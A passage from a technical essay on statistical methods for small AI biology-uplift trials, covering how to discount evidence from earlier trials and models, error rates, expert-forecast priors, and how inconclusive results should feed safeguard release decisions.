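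At full weight, the prior adds as much information as about 54 more people per arm would, so it outweighs the new trial's 32 participants. At a quarter weight, it adds as much as about 13 more per arm. These figures depend on the new trial's success rates, because each participant contributes less information about the risk ratio when there are few successes.

The result also depends on which number the team takes from the earlier trial. Hong and colleagues' model gave 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for completing the three core tasks, which would be a closer match if the new trial also used a complete workflow. With that prior at full weight, the probability of a doubling falls from 27% to 20%, although both priors come from the same 153 people and the same model. The statistician Sander Greenland worries about this kind of freedom. He said in Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs*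 (2026) that the FDA may be giving researchers an opportunity to massage their data towards the outcome they want. A developer testing its own model has a motive to choose the most reassuring prior, so it should fix the choice before the trial starts.

### Estimating how much trials differ

A weight of one quarter is hard to justify by itself. The meta-analytic-predictive prior starts from a question that is easier to discuss: how much do results vary from one trial to another? Like the hierarchical model of Active Site's five tasks, it assumes a common distribution, this time for the true values in the earlier trials and the new one:

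θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_H, θ_new ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here μ is the average across trials, τ is the spread between them and H is the number of earlier trials. The model estimates μ and τ from the earlier trials, and its prediction for θ_new becomes the prior. *Dual‐Criterion Approach Incorporating Historical Information to Seek Accelerated Approval* uses this method to borrow survival data from earlier control arms.

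With one earlier trial and a flat prior on μ, the prediction has variance s₀² + 2τ². The τ² appears twice because both the earlier trial and the new one may differ from the average. If control rates vary between trials with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, 100 earlier control participants count as about 24. Giving the earlier trial a quarter weight is therefore roughly the same as assuming a spread of 5 points. Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2023) note in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* that weighting the earlier data and assuming a spread between trials correspond exactly when outcomes are normally distributed and the weight is fixed.

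Adding earlier trials strengthens the prior, but only up to a limit. With a spread of 5 points between trials, three earlier trials of 100 people each count as about 41 people, and ten count as about 55. Even with unlimited earlier trials, the effective sample size would stay below 64, because the new trial could still differ from their average.

The weak point of this method is τ, the spread between trials, because a few trials can't estimate it precisely. Even if a team knew the true control rates of three earlier trials exactly, its 95% interval for τ would run from about half the observed spread to six times it. How much the team borrows from those trials would then depend mostly on the prior it chooses for τ. There are even fewer comparable trials for estimating uplift. Giving Active Site's result a quarter weight corresponds to a τ of about 0.4 on the log scale, which means the risk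 ratio in a typical trial differs from the average by a factor of about 1.5. Halving τ to 0.2 lowers the probability of a doubling in the worked example from 51% to 38%.

The model also assumes that the trials are exchangeable. The FDA draft explains that this means you could not use the values of unlabeled results to guess which trial each came from. This assumption may be reasonable for control rates, but it is less reasonable for uplift from successive AI models, because most people would guess that the largest uplift came from the newest model.

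For cases like this, the FDA draft suggests adding a parameter for the expected difference between the old and new results. Suppose a team expects the new model's risk ratio to be 1.5 times Active Site's estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale. The probability of a doubling is then 64%, the same as without borrowing, but the credible interval narrows from 1.0–5.3 to 1.2–4.3. The team would need separate evidence for the factor of 1.5. The FDA draft recommends this approach only if there is reliable evidence of the size of the difference or reason to suspect one.

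### Discounts that depend on the new data

The methods described so far fix all or most of the discount before the new results arrive. Dynamic borrowing reduces the weight on the earlier evidence when the new data conflict with it.

A robust meta-analytic-predictive prior is a mixture of an informative part and a vague part:

prior = w × informative part + (1 − w) × vague part

The team sets w in advance as the probability that the earlier evidence applies. The data then update this weight to

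w × m₁ ÷ [w × m₁ + (1 − w) × m₀]

where m₁ and m₀ are the probabilities that the informative and vague parts gave to the new result. If the new result is very surprising under the informative part, its weight falls towards zero. The vague part matters too. If it spreads its probability over implausible values, it predicts every realistic result poorly, and the informative part keeps its weight even when it should lose it.

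A commensurate prior centres the new value on the old one and estimates how far apart they are likely to be:

θ_new ~ Normal(θ_old, ν²)

The smaller ν is, the more the analysis borrows from the earlier trials. The team gives ν its own prior, and a large gap between the old and new results shifts the posterior for ν upwards.

The power prior has adaptive versions as well. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues use one that calculates the weight directly from the gap between the old and new estimates:

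δ = s₀² ÷ [max(gap², s₀² + s₁²) − s₁²]

The earlier evidence keeps a weight of 1 until the gap between the two log risk ratios exceeds its own standard error. In the worked example, the new trial's risk ratio was 2.33 and the old one's was 1.42, but the earlier evidence still gets full weight because the gap is 0.50 and its standard error is 0.53. The weight would fall to about a quarter if the new trial had 18 successes against 6.

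| Method | Setting | Probability that the risk ratio exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | None | 64% |
| Power prior | Weight of one quarter | 51% |
| Meta-analytic-predictive | τ = 0.4 | 51% |
| Meta-analytic-predictive | τ = 0.2 | 38% |
| Robust mixture | w = one half | 36% |
| Adaptive power prior | Weight calculated from the data | 27% |
| Full borrowing | Weight of 1 | 27% |

*Active Site's 1.42 as the earlier estimate and 14 of 32 against 6 of 32 as the new trial. The vague part of the mixture centres on no uplift, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale.*

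The two adaptive methods at the bottom of the table borrow more than a fixed weight of one quarter does. In the robust mixture, the weight on the informative part rises from 50% to 64%.

### Why small trials miss the conflict

Dynamic borrowing protects a team only if the new trial can show that the old evidence is wrong, which a small trial usually can't do. One form of dynamic borrowing is a robust prior, which for the control rate might put half its weight on the earlier 20 successes in 100 people and half on a flat prior.

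| Successes among 32 new control participants | Weight on the earlier evidence afterwards |
|---|---|
| 6 (19%) | 84% |
| 10 (31%) | 64% |
| 13 (41%) | 22% |
| 16 (50%) | 2% |

Any result from 2 to 11 successes raises the weight above its starting value of 50%. If the true success rate without AI has risen from 20% to 30%, the new trial still gives a result in that range about 77% of the time, so the team would usually become more confident in evidence that no longer applies. In a trial ten times as large, 100 successes among 320 people would lower the weight to about 36%.

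"Test-then-pool", a cruder method described in *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, has the same problem. Researchers test whether the old and new control rates differ and pool the data unless the difference is significant, which treats a null result as proof of agreement. With a two-sided 5% test, the new control arm would need at least 13 successes for its rate to be significantly higher. If its true rate is 30%, that happens only about 13% of the time.

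Giving the weight δ a prior of its own and estimating it from the data doesn't help much. *Augmenting Treatment Arms With External Data Through Propensity‐Score Weighted Power Priors* describes this approach, called a "modified power prior". In the worked uplift example, with a flat prior on δ, its average moves only from 50% before the trial to about 54% afterwards, because the single gap between one old result and one new one is little evidence about how much to borrow.

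A team running a small trial should therefore choose the discount by argument in advance, and rely on dynamic borrowing only to protect against large conflicts. It should also report the result without borrowing alongside the main result, for readers who distrust the prior.

### What borrowing does to error rates

*Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) proves that in many common designs, borrowing from earlier data can't raise power without also raising the risk of false positives, even when the amount of borrowing adapts to the data. The proof applies wherever a uniformly most powerful test exists, meaning a test that has the highest possible power against every effect size for its false-positive rate. Once the earlier data are in, they are fixed numbers, so a test that borrows from them is a rule for deciding which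 new results count as positive. It therefore can't have more power than the most powerful rule with the same false-positive rate.

In one of their examples, a trial treats 40 children and tests whether more than 20% respond. Without borrowing, at least 13 must respond, and the false-positive rate is 4.3%. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults responded to the same treatment. A direct calculation shows that if the researchers count the adults in full and keep the same 95% posterior threshold, 11 responding children are enough. This raises power, but it also raises the false-positive rate to about 16%. The researchers could have had the same power and false-positive rate without the adult data by requiring only 11 children to respond.

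The worked uplift example behaves the same way. Suppose the team reports uplift if the posterior probability of any uplift exceeds 95%, and reports that uplift is less than a doubling if the posterior probability of at least a doubling is under 5%.

| Verdict | True risk ratio | No borrowing | Quarter weight | Full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports uplift (false positive) | 1 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
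| Reports uplift (correct) | 2 | 50% | 52% | 64% |
| Reports less than a doubling (false reassurance) | 2 | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| Reports less than a doubling (correct) | 1 | 50% | 51% | 63% |

*32 people per arm, with the standard error of the log risk ratio held at 0.419.*

Full borrowing makes the trial more likely to reach a verdict in either direction, but it also makes both kinds of error about twice as common. An ordinary test at the 10% level would detect a doubling as often as full borrowing does. Quarter-weight borrowing hardly changes the results, partly because the earlier estimate lies between no uplift and a doubling, so it is not strong evidence for either.

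Adaptive discounts reduce the extra false positives caused by misleading earlier data, but don't eliminate them. In 2023, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues simulated trials with 25 new participants, 20 earlier ones and a nominal false-positive rate of 2.5%. When the true effect was half a standard deviation in the earlier participants and zero in the new ones, giving the earlier data a fixed half weight produced a false-positive rate of 12% on average, and 42% with the most misleading earlier data. With the adaptive power prior, the rate averaged 10.5% and never exceeded about 21%.

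Borrowing only the control rate is a partial exception, because it can reduce both errors at once if the rate has not changed. In the earlier table, at a true control rate of 20%, the false-positive rate is 3% and power is higher than without borrowing. The gain disappears if the rate has changed enough. According to *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025), the false-positive rate of a trial with normally distributed outcomes and a fixed prior can approach 100% as the true control rate moves away from the earlier one, and no fixed posterior threshold prevents this.

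Calderazzo and colleagues propose capping the significance level in advance. After the trial, the team works out which significance level an ordinary test would need to reach the same verdict as the test with borrowing, and uses the cap if that level is higher. Suppose 12 of the 39 new control participants succeed, or 31%, compared with 20% in the earlier data. The test with borrowing is then about as lenient as an ordinary test at the 17% level, so a team with a 10% cap would use 10%. The method also sets a lower limit, which prevents the borrowed data from making uplift too hard to detect and may be more important than the cap in a misuse trial.

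Borrowing can help somewhat more when a trial tests several things at once. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) studies trials of one drug in several diseases, where all the data are new and no single test is best against every possible pattern of effects. Researchers can then gain power against the patterns they consider most relevant, but lose power against others. An uplift trial that tested several AI models at once might gain power in a similar way, though most borrowing methods would still not control false positives automatically.

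Some researchers openly accept the extra false positives. *Bayesian methods*, a paper on sepsis trials, defends the plan for the Tigris trial, which borrows the treatment effect from the earlier EUPHRATES trial. It concedes that requiring a higher posterior probability would cancel the gain in power, and that a team mainly concerned about false positives has no reason to use such a prior. *Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* (2022) similarly argues that trust in the earlier data can justify a reasonable increase in false positives, provided that researchers calculate its size.

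This argument is weaker when the goal is reassurance, because a mistake could then lead a developer to release a dangerous model based on a trial of a different one. An uplift team could reasonably borrow from earlier trials when testing for uplift but not when testing whether uplift is below the margin.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods is the most detailed official account of how to justify an informative prior, though it is not binding and covers only drugs and biological products. The FDA took comments on the draft until 13 March (Federal Register, 2026) and does not appear to have issued a final version as of early October 2026.

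If the company and the agency agree to judge a trial on posterior probabilities alone, the company reports averages over the prior instead of the false-positive rate. These averages include the probability of success and the share of positive verdicts that are correct. The company should also repeat these calculations with other plausible priors, including pessimistic ones.

The FDA also advises against using the rise in false positives to measure how much a trial has borrowed. It argues that this is inconsistent, because the false positive rate is calculated assuming there is no effect, while the prior assumes there is one. It recommends calculating the effective sample size instead, over the whole plausible range of results, and reporting the average and maximum. With dynamic borrowing, the company has to recalculate the effective sample size after the trial.

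This position is reasonable if the prior is sound. But outsiders will often doubt the prior in an uplift trial, and the false-positive and false-reassurance rates show them how often the trial would reach a wrong conclusion if the prior is wrong. A team can report both rates along with the effective sample size.

Much of the draft is about preventing selective use of evidence. The company should search systematically for all relevant data, including data that suggest a smaller effect, and explain why it left out any source. It should decide in advance how to build the prior, in some cases before it has seen the results of the trials it will borrow from. It should simulate what happens when the new data conflict with the prior, compare the design with simpler ones, and report the final result under several degrees of borrowing.

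An uplift team could follow the same steps in a few pages. For the imagined trial, the team might register a plan to borrow 100 earlier participants at a quarter weight for the control arm, borrow none for the AI arm, and also report the analysis without borrowing. The plan would list every known trial of the same task and include the table of error rates for control rates from 10% to 40%. If the earlier trial is still running, the team can choose the weight before anyone knows whether that trial's result is reassuring.

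## Whether results from earlier models apply to the next one

Borrowing from earlier trials usually depends on exchangeability: before seeing the data, the team has no reason to expect the new trial's true effect to be larger or smaller than the earlier ones. In symbols, shuffling the trials leaves the joint distribution of their true effects unchanged:

p(θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, θ_new) = p(θ_new, θ₁, θ₂, θ₃), and the same for every other order

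A team can check the exchangeability assumption against its own beliefs. If three earlier trials and a new one are exchangeable, each has a 25% chance of having the largest true uplift. Anyone who would give the new trial a higher chance doesn't think the trials are exchangeable. Most people would, because developers release new models when they are better than the old ones.

This makes the error from borrowing predictable. Suppose a new model triples the success rate, and the team uses Active Site's pooled risk ratio of 1.42 as its prior. With 32 people per arm, the combined estimate would average about 1.9 if the team counted the earlier result in full, and 2.4 if it gave that result a quarter of its weight. Both estimates are below the true ratio of 3, so the new model would look safer than it is.

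More evidence about old models makes the problem worse. If the new model exactly doubles success, a team that counts Active Site's result in full would wrongly report that it less than doubles success about 9% of the time. With three earlier trials of that size and the same result, the team would make this error 53% of the time.

### What changes between trials

| Change | Success rate without AI | Measured uplift |
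|---|---|---|
| Stronger models | Same | Up |
| People more practised with AI | Same, or up if they have learned biology from it | Probably up |
| AI inside ordinary search tools | Up, unless the team blocks it | Down |
| Different safeguards | Same | Down if stricter, up if looser |
| Different tasks or scoring | Either way | Either way |

The evidence for the top row is good. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that later studies could find more uplift because 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held back the AI arm in the Active Site trial. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions. SecureBio later tested a pre-release OpenAI model that scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who took the test. Luca Righetti points out in a post for METR (2026) that other companies may need months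 to build useful tools around a model, so uplift can also grow after release without any change to the model itself.

People also have room to get better at using AI. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22% on parts of the virology test and novices with AI averaged 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% alone. Part of that gap exists because the novices had older models. But Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices using them, so better users could get more from the same model. Practice might also make people more sceptical. In the Active Site trial, the AI arm's belief that the models were helping fell between weeks 2 and 8, while the control arm increasingly believed that AI would have helped.

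Changes in the control arm's tools can make the trend in uplift misleading. Active Site blocked AI summaries in search engines, and only four of the 76 people in the control arm reported using AI tools occasionally. A later team might allow those summaries because everyone now has them. If that raised the control arm's success rate from 20% to 30% while the AI arm's rate stayed at 40%, the risk ratio would fall from 2 to 1.3. Teams should therefore report the AI arm's success rate as well as the uplift.

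A model's safeguards can change without any change to the model itself. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of the same models with 542 biology prompts. Over about a month, most models' scores barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to 57%. Uplift trials mostly use harmless tasks, so a change like that could directly affect their results. The models in the Active Site trial had no safety classifiers, so uplift might be lower in a trial of the versions sold to the public. The difference might be small, though, since 89.6% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

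A small change in scoring can also make two trials hard to compare. Active Site originally required 100 billion genome copies per millilitre for success at virus production. Hong and colleagues lowered this to 20 billion after the trial, but before they knew who was in which arm, because they could give participants only small volumes of plasmid. The correction was reasonable, but a team using the original threshold would probably record fewer successes in both arms.

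### When new models arrive during the trial

The models available in the Active Site trial changed while it ran. It began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others. Participants could use GPT-5 for only the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five. The result is therefore mostly the effect of the models available at the start, though "the effect of mid-2025 models" is still an accurate description.

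Such a trial could miss most of an improvement between models. Suppose GPT-5 would have multiplied the risk ratio by 1.5 if people had used it from the first day, and that its effect on the log scale is proportional to the share of sessions in which people use it. If everyone had switched on day 28, the trial's risk ratio would have risen by a factor of only about 1.13. The factor would be smaller if few people switched. When Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' study, only 11% of participants used it.

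Splitting the data at day 28 wouldn't solve this. The control arm covers the same dates, but the people who had not yet succeeded by then could differ between the arms, so random assignment would no longer make the arms comparable. The whole trial also had only nine completions, which would leave very little data to compare.

A team that expects a new model to be released during its trial could instead give that model to a random half of the AI arm. Both halves would have the same tasks, dates and control group, so the difference between them would be a direct estimate of how much the new model adds. The estimate would be imprecise with fewer than 40 people in each half, but it is what the next team most needs for its prior. A new trial can get the same information by giving one arm an old model, which links its results to the earlier ones.

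### Ways to adjust the prior

#### A discount that grows with the gap

A team can count old evidence for less as models move on. One simple version is

δ = ½^(g/h)

where δ is the weight on the earlier trial, g is the gap between the old and new models, and h is the gap at which the evidence loses half its weight. If the team measures the gap in months and sets h to six, a trial from the summer of 2025 has a weight of about 18% fifteen months later. At that weight, Active Site's pooled estimate adds as much information as about 10 people per arm, compared with 54 at full weight.

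The discount reduces the error, but the prior still pulls the estimate toward 1.42. If the new model triples success, the average estimate is about 2.5. The choice of h is also hard to defend, because months are a poor measure of capability. A benchmark score would be better only if it predicted laboratory results.

#### A trend across releases

A trend prior deals with the direction. It assumes that the log risk ratio changes steadily from one model to the next:

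θⱼ = a + b × tⱼ + eⱼ

Here tⱼ is the model's release date or capability score, b is the slope and eⱼ is the variation that the trend doesn't explain. The team fits the line to earlier trials and centres the prior on the line's value for the new model. Extending a line beyond the data is much less precise than averaging, as the table shows for earlier trials that are each as informative as Active Site's.

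| Earlier trials | Value of the prior if effects are equal | Value if the team estimates a trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 108 people per arm | 11 |
| 3 | 162 | 23 |
| 4 | 215 | 36 |

*Equally spaced trials, with the new one a step later and no variation around the line.*

If the analysis has to estimate a trend across models, two earlier trials give a fifth as much information about the next model as one trial would if there were no trend. So far there is only one laboratory trial of this size, so the slope would have to come entirely from the team's judgement. The trend may also not be linear. In a workflow of several steps, better models might make little difference until they help people complete the step where most fail, and then completion could rise quickly. A team also shouldn't assume that every release helps more than the last, since people in Anthropic's protocol trials made more critical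 mistakes with Claude Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5.

#### A shift based on benchmarks

Benchmarks are available for every model within days, so it is tempting to use them to move the centre of the prior:

new centre = old log risk ratio + λ × gain on the benchmark

The share of a benchmark gain that carries over to the laboratory, λ, is hard to estimate. Comparing two studies of mid-2025 models gives a rough estimate. The risk ratio was about 3.5 on Zhang and colleagues' computer-based tasks and 1.42 on a typical laboratory task. On the log scale, the laboratory effect is 28% of the effect on the computer-based tasks, but the interval for the laboratory effect is consistent with a share anywhere from below zero to 77%. The two studies also had different tasks and participants.

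Suppose a new model doubles the uplift on computer-based tasks. The table combines the shifted prior, at full weight, with the hypothetical trial's halfway result of 14 successes against 6.

| Share that carries over (λ) | Centre of the prior | Probability that the new model at least doubles success |
|---|---|---|
| −24% | 1.2 | 15% |
| 28% | 1.7 | 44% |
| 77% | 2.4 | 76% |

The team could get almost any answer it wanted by choosing λ, so an honest analysis has to include the uncertainty. Including only the uncertainty in the laboratory estimate cuts the prior's weight from the equivalent of 54 people per arm to about 22, and the probability of a doubling is then 54%.

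λ probably won't stay the same either. Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why strong benchmark scores did not lead to strong laboratory results. One is that benchmarks use questions written by experts in technical language, whereas novices may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. If so, models that handle badly written questions better will close part of the gap. The other is that benchmarks don't test physical skill. Better written answers won't help much with that. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

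More realistic benchmarks could help predict uplift from the next model. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because existing benchmarks may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. But these tasks measure the performance of an AI agent, not a novice, and only trials with people can show how well that performance predicts uplift. Until there are at least two laboratory trials with different models, a benchmark shift is best used as one scenario among several.

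#### Borrowing only the control rate

Reusing control-group data from earlier trials remains the most defensible kind of borrowing across models, although it saves few participants. If the control group's success rate drifts, it will probably rise, because people without AI get better search tools and may have learned from chatbots before the trial. Using an old rate would then make the new model's uplift look too large, which is a safer mistake in a misuse trial than making it look too small.

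### Expert forecasts as priors

If earlier trials are out of date, a team could ask experts what they expect of the new model. The survey by Parry and colleagues offers a rare test of this approach because it collected forecasts of the Active Site trial before anyone had seen the results. The survey included 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

The median forecasts, 12% completion without AI and 27% with it, imply a risk ratio of 2.25. If Active Site had used a prior centred there, with a 95% range from 1.0 to 4.9, the trial would have appeared to show uplift even though the AI arm did slightly worse, with four completions against five. The estimated risk ratio would have been about 1.7, with a 94% probability that AI helped, compared with about 36% under a flat prior. Both probabilities are rough, because the normal approximation is poor with so few successes.

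That mistake at least errs on the side of caution, unlike the one from borrowing from weaker models. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters overestimate treatment effects in social science studies on average. However, Parry and colleagues note that AI benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected in the near term. So a team can't apply one simple correction to every forecast.

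It is also unclear whose forecasts to use. The superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately, but the virologists' median forecasts of 30% and 40% imply a risk ratio of 1.33, almost the same as the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues' model later gave for the core tasks. The groups were also small, and when Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, superforecasters had the lowest medians and virologists the highest in just over 75% of the samples.

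In the follow-up survey, the median forecaster, having learned the results, expected 7% of participants in the AI arm to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ranged only from 6% to 7.5%.

Using that range as a prior would be a serious mistake. A bell curve whose middle half matched the range would carry as much information about the success rate as data from about 530 people, but the forecasters' main evidence was an AI arm of 77 people, of whom four succeeded. The range measures disagreement among the forecasters, not each forecaster's uncertainty. They had also seen the same result and the same set of forecasts, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. And they answered before Rodriguez and colleagues had shown how often wrong advice from the models contributed to failure.

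To build a usable prior, a team would ask each forecaster for a full probability distribution and average the distributions. The variance of that average is

average variance within forecasters + variance between their central estimates

so it includes both doubt and disagreement. Forecasts are also valuable without entering the analysis at all. Righetti found the registered predictions a very useful reference point for interpreting the Active Site result.

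### Reporting a sceptical and a worried prior

None of these methods produces a prior that everyone would accept. A team can instead choose two priors that represent the views of reasonable people on opposite sides, register both, and report the result under each.

For the imagined trial, the sceptical prior could centre on no uplift and give a 5% chance that AI at least doubles the success rate. The worried prior could centre on a doubling and give a 5% chance that AI doesn't help. On the log scale, both have a standard deviation of 0.42, about the same as the standard error of the trial's halfway result, so each prior gets about as much weight as the data at that point.

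| Prior | 14 against 6: any uplift | 14 against 6: at least a doubling | 7 against 6: any uplift | 7 against 6: at least a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 92% | 18% | 58% | 2.5% |
| Flat | 98% | 64% | 62% | 14% |
| Worried | 99.5% | 60% | 93% | 24% |

*Posterior probabilities with 32 people per arm, normal approximation on the log scale.*

With 14 successes against 6, a sceptic and a worried reader should agree that the AI system probably helps, but not on whether it doubles success. The worried prior gives a slightly lower probability of a doubling than the flat prior because it centres on a ratio of 2 and the observed ratio was 2.33. With 7 successes against 6, the sceptic could rule out a doubling at the 5% level, while the worried reader would still give it a one-in-four chance.

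More participants would narrow the disagreement. If about 105 people per arm had the same success rates as in the result of 7 against 6, even someone who started with the worried prior would put the chance of a doubling below 5%.

The method works only if both priors are plausible. A developer could choose a worried prior so mild that it always leads to the same conclusion as the sceptical one, and a critic could choose one so extreme that no affordable trial would change the conclusion. It helps to have someone outside the company choose the worried prior before the trial starts.

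### How strong a prior would change the verdict

In a tipping-point analysis, the team starts with the verdict and calculates how strong a prior would have to be to change it. Readers can then decide whether a prior that strong is reasonable.

Suppose the team will tighten safeguards if a doubling is more likely than not. With a flat prior and 14 successes against 6, the probability of a doubling is 64%, so it would tighten them. Giving weight to Active Site's result lowers the probability, which reaches 50% when the weight is

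δ* = s₀²(m₁ − c) ÷ [s₁²(c − m₀)]

where c is the log of 2, m₀ and s₀ are the earlier log risk ratio and its standard deviation, and m₁ and s₁ are the new ones. This gives 27%. The team tightens safeguards if the earlier trial counts for less than about a quarter, and doesn't if it counts for more.

| Verdict from a flat prior | Result | Prior that would overturn it | Value of that prior |
|---|---|---|---|
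| A doubling is more likely than not | 14 against 6, 32 per arm | Active Site's 1.42 at a weight above 27% | 14 people per arm |
| Some uplift, with over 95% probability | 14 against 6, 32 per arm | Centred on no uplift, 95% range 0.32–3.2 or narrower | 16 people per arm |
| Some uplift, with over 95% probability | 26 against 13, 64 per arm | Centred on no uplift, 95% range 0.58–1.7 or narrower | 71 people per arm |

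The middle row shows that the halfway verdict is fragile. Anyone who was 95% sure before the trial that AI would change the success rate by less than a factor of three, up or down, would not accept it. To overturn the completed trial's verdict, a prior would have to carry more information than the trial itself, and few people could justify such a prior.

The team can also calculate how strong a prior it would need to reach a verdict that the data alone do not support. At 7 against 6, the flat prior leaves a 14% chance of a doubling. To bring this below 5%, a prior centred on no uplift would have to carry as much information as at least 26 people per arm, and the trial has 32 per arm. Active Site's pooled estimate, even at full weight, only lowers the chance to 7%. A team that declared the model reassuring on this evidence would need its prior to supply almost half of the information behind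 the claim.

Calculating a tipping point can replace a vague argument about priors with a specific question. At 14 against 6, with Active Site's result at full weight, the probability of a doubling is 27%. It passes 50% if the new model's risk ratio is expected to be at least 1.3 times the earlier one. People who disagree about the verdict can then debate whether a 2026 model helps novices 1.3 times as much as the mid-2025 models did. That is still hard to answer, but evidence about wrong advice and changes in user skill is directly relevant.

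If a different plausible prior would change the verdict, the report should state this next to the verdict. For the halfway result, it might say that "a doubling is more likely than not unless the 2025 trial counts for more than about a quarter." Without that condition, readers could mistake an assumption about earlier models for a finding about the new one. Two teams could also announce opposite conclusions from the same data and appear to disagree about the facts.

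The team still has to set some things in advance, including the threshold for each verdict and the kinds of prior it will vary. Otherwise it could vary only the assumptions that leave its preferred verdict unchanged.

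## Turning a small trial's result into a release decision

A developer has to decide how to release a model even if the trial is inconclusive. At the halfway look in the imagined trial, 7 people had succeeded with AI and 6 without it. The difference was far from significant, but with flat priors there was an 11% probability that uplift exceeded a 15-point margin. Whether 11% is low enough to relax the safeguards depends on how much worse it would be to relax them when uplift exceeds the margin than to keep them when it doesn't.

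### A threshold from two costs

A miss means relaxing the safeguards on a model whose uplift is above the margin. Its cost, M, is the harm that the safeguards would have prevented. A false alarm means keeping strict safeguards on a model whose uplift is below the margin. Its cost, F, is the useful work that they block. If p is the probability that uplift is above the margin, the expected cost of relaxing the safeguards is p × M, and the expected cost of keeping them is (1 − p) × F. Keeping them is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which means

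p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. The 11% probability is above that, so the developer should keep the safeguards even though the trial's result was not statistically significant. The table shows the choice for this result and three possible final results.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | 13 against 13 (1.7%) | 16 against 13 (8%) | 7 against 6 (11%) | 21 against 13 (35%) |
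|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Relax | Relax | Relax | Relax |
| 3 | 25% | Relax | Relax | Relax | Keep |
| 9 | 10% | Relax | Relax | Keep | Keep |
| 19 | 5% | Relax | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 99 | 1% | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |

*In brackets, the probability that uplift exceeds 15 points, with flat priors and a normal approximation. The result of 7 against 6 has 32 people per arm and the others have 64.*

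None of the four results is significant, but they lead to different decisions for most judgments of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For the result of 7 against 6, the decision changes when a miss is about eight times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the developer could relax the safeguards only if the AI arm did worse than the control arm. A developer who believes that ratio should run a larger trial or spend the money on safeguards.

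The formula treats every uplift above the margin as equally harmful, although an uplift of 40 points would be worse than one of 16. A team that could estimate the harm at each level of uplift could instead average that harm over the posterior. Few teams can make those estimates, and a single ratio is easier to debate.

Statistics can't determine the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm. A developer knows how many customers false alarms drive away and how much research they block, but most of the harm from a miss would fall on people outside the company, which gives the developer a reason to set the ratio too low. A regulator or an independent panel is better placed to set it, after hearing from biosecurity experts about misses and from working biologists about false alarms.

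In practice, the companies make the release decision themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, but they need approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust if their case relies heavily on other developers' models posing similar risks. Neither company gives a value for the cost ratio. Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties judged whether each developer's safety argument was adequate.

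### Three verdicts and a default action

A trial with separate boundaries for uplift and reassurance can show uplift, rule out uplift above the margin, or be inconclusive because the result crosses neither boundary. If a large trial crosses both, showing uplift but ruling out uplift above the margin, the decision should be based on the margin.

The plan also needs a default action for an inconclusive result. With 64 people per arm, a 15-point margin and one analysis at the end, the imagined trial performs as follows:

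| True uplift | Uplift shown | Above margin excluded | Inconclusive | Wrong decision if the default is to relax | Wrong decision if the default is to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 68% | 27% | 5% | 32% |
| 15 points | 60% | 5% | 35% | 40% | 5% |

*20% success rate without AI, one-sided 5% levels, normal approximation.*

Changing the default lowers the chance of a miss from 40% to 5%, while most statistical choices have a smaller effect. Choosing between Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, for example, changes the power of a trial this size by only about 3 percentage points.

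An inconclusive verdict is also weak evidence, because it is only 1.3 times as likely when uplift is 15 points as when there is none. The team therefore has to decide mainly from other evidence and from how bad each possible mistake would be. If missing uplift above the margin is 19 times as bad as adding unneeded safeguards, then safeguards are the default after any result that leaves more than a 5% probability of uplift above the margin.

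The default after an inconclusive result also affects developers' incentives. If the default lets a developer relax its safeguards, the cheapest way to get permission is to run a tiny trial. With five people per arm, even a system that raised success from 20% to 60% would usually produce an inconclusive result and pass. If the safeguards stay in place instead, a developer that believes its model is harmless has a reason to pay for a larger trial.

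### How developers treat inconclusive evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted before they had conclusive evidence. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company use its lower standard of safeguards only for models "sufficiently far away" from a dangerous capability threshold. A model that might have reached the threshold therefore needed the higher standard, ASL-3, which includes classifiers that block dangerous requests.

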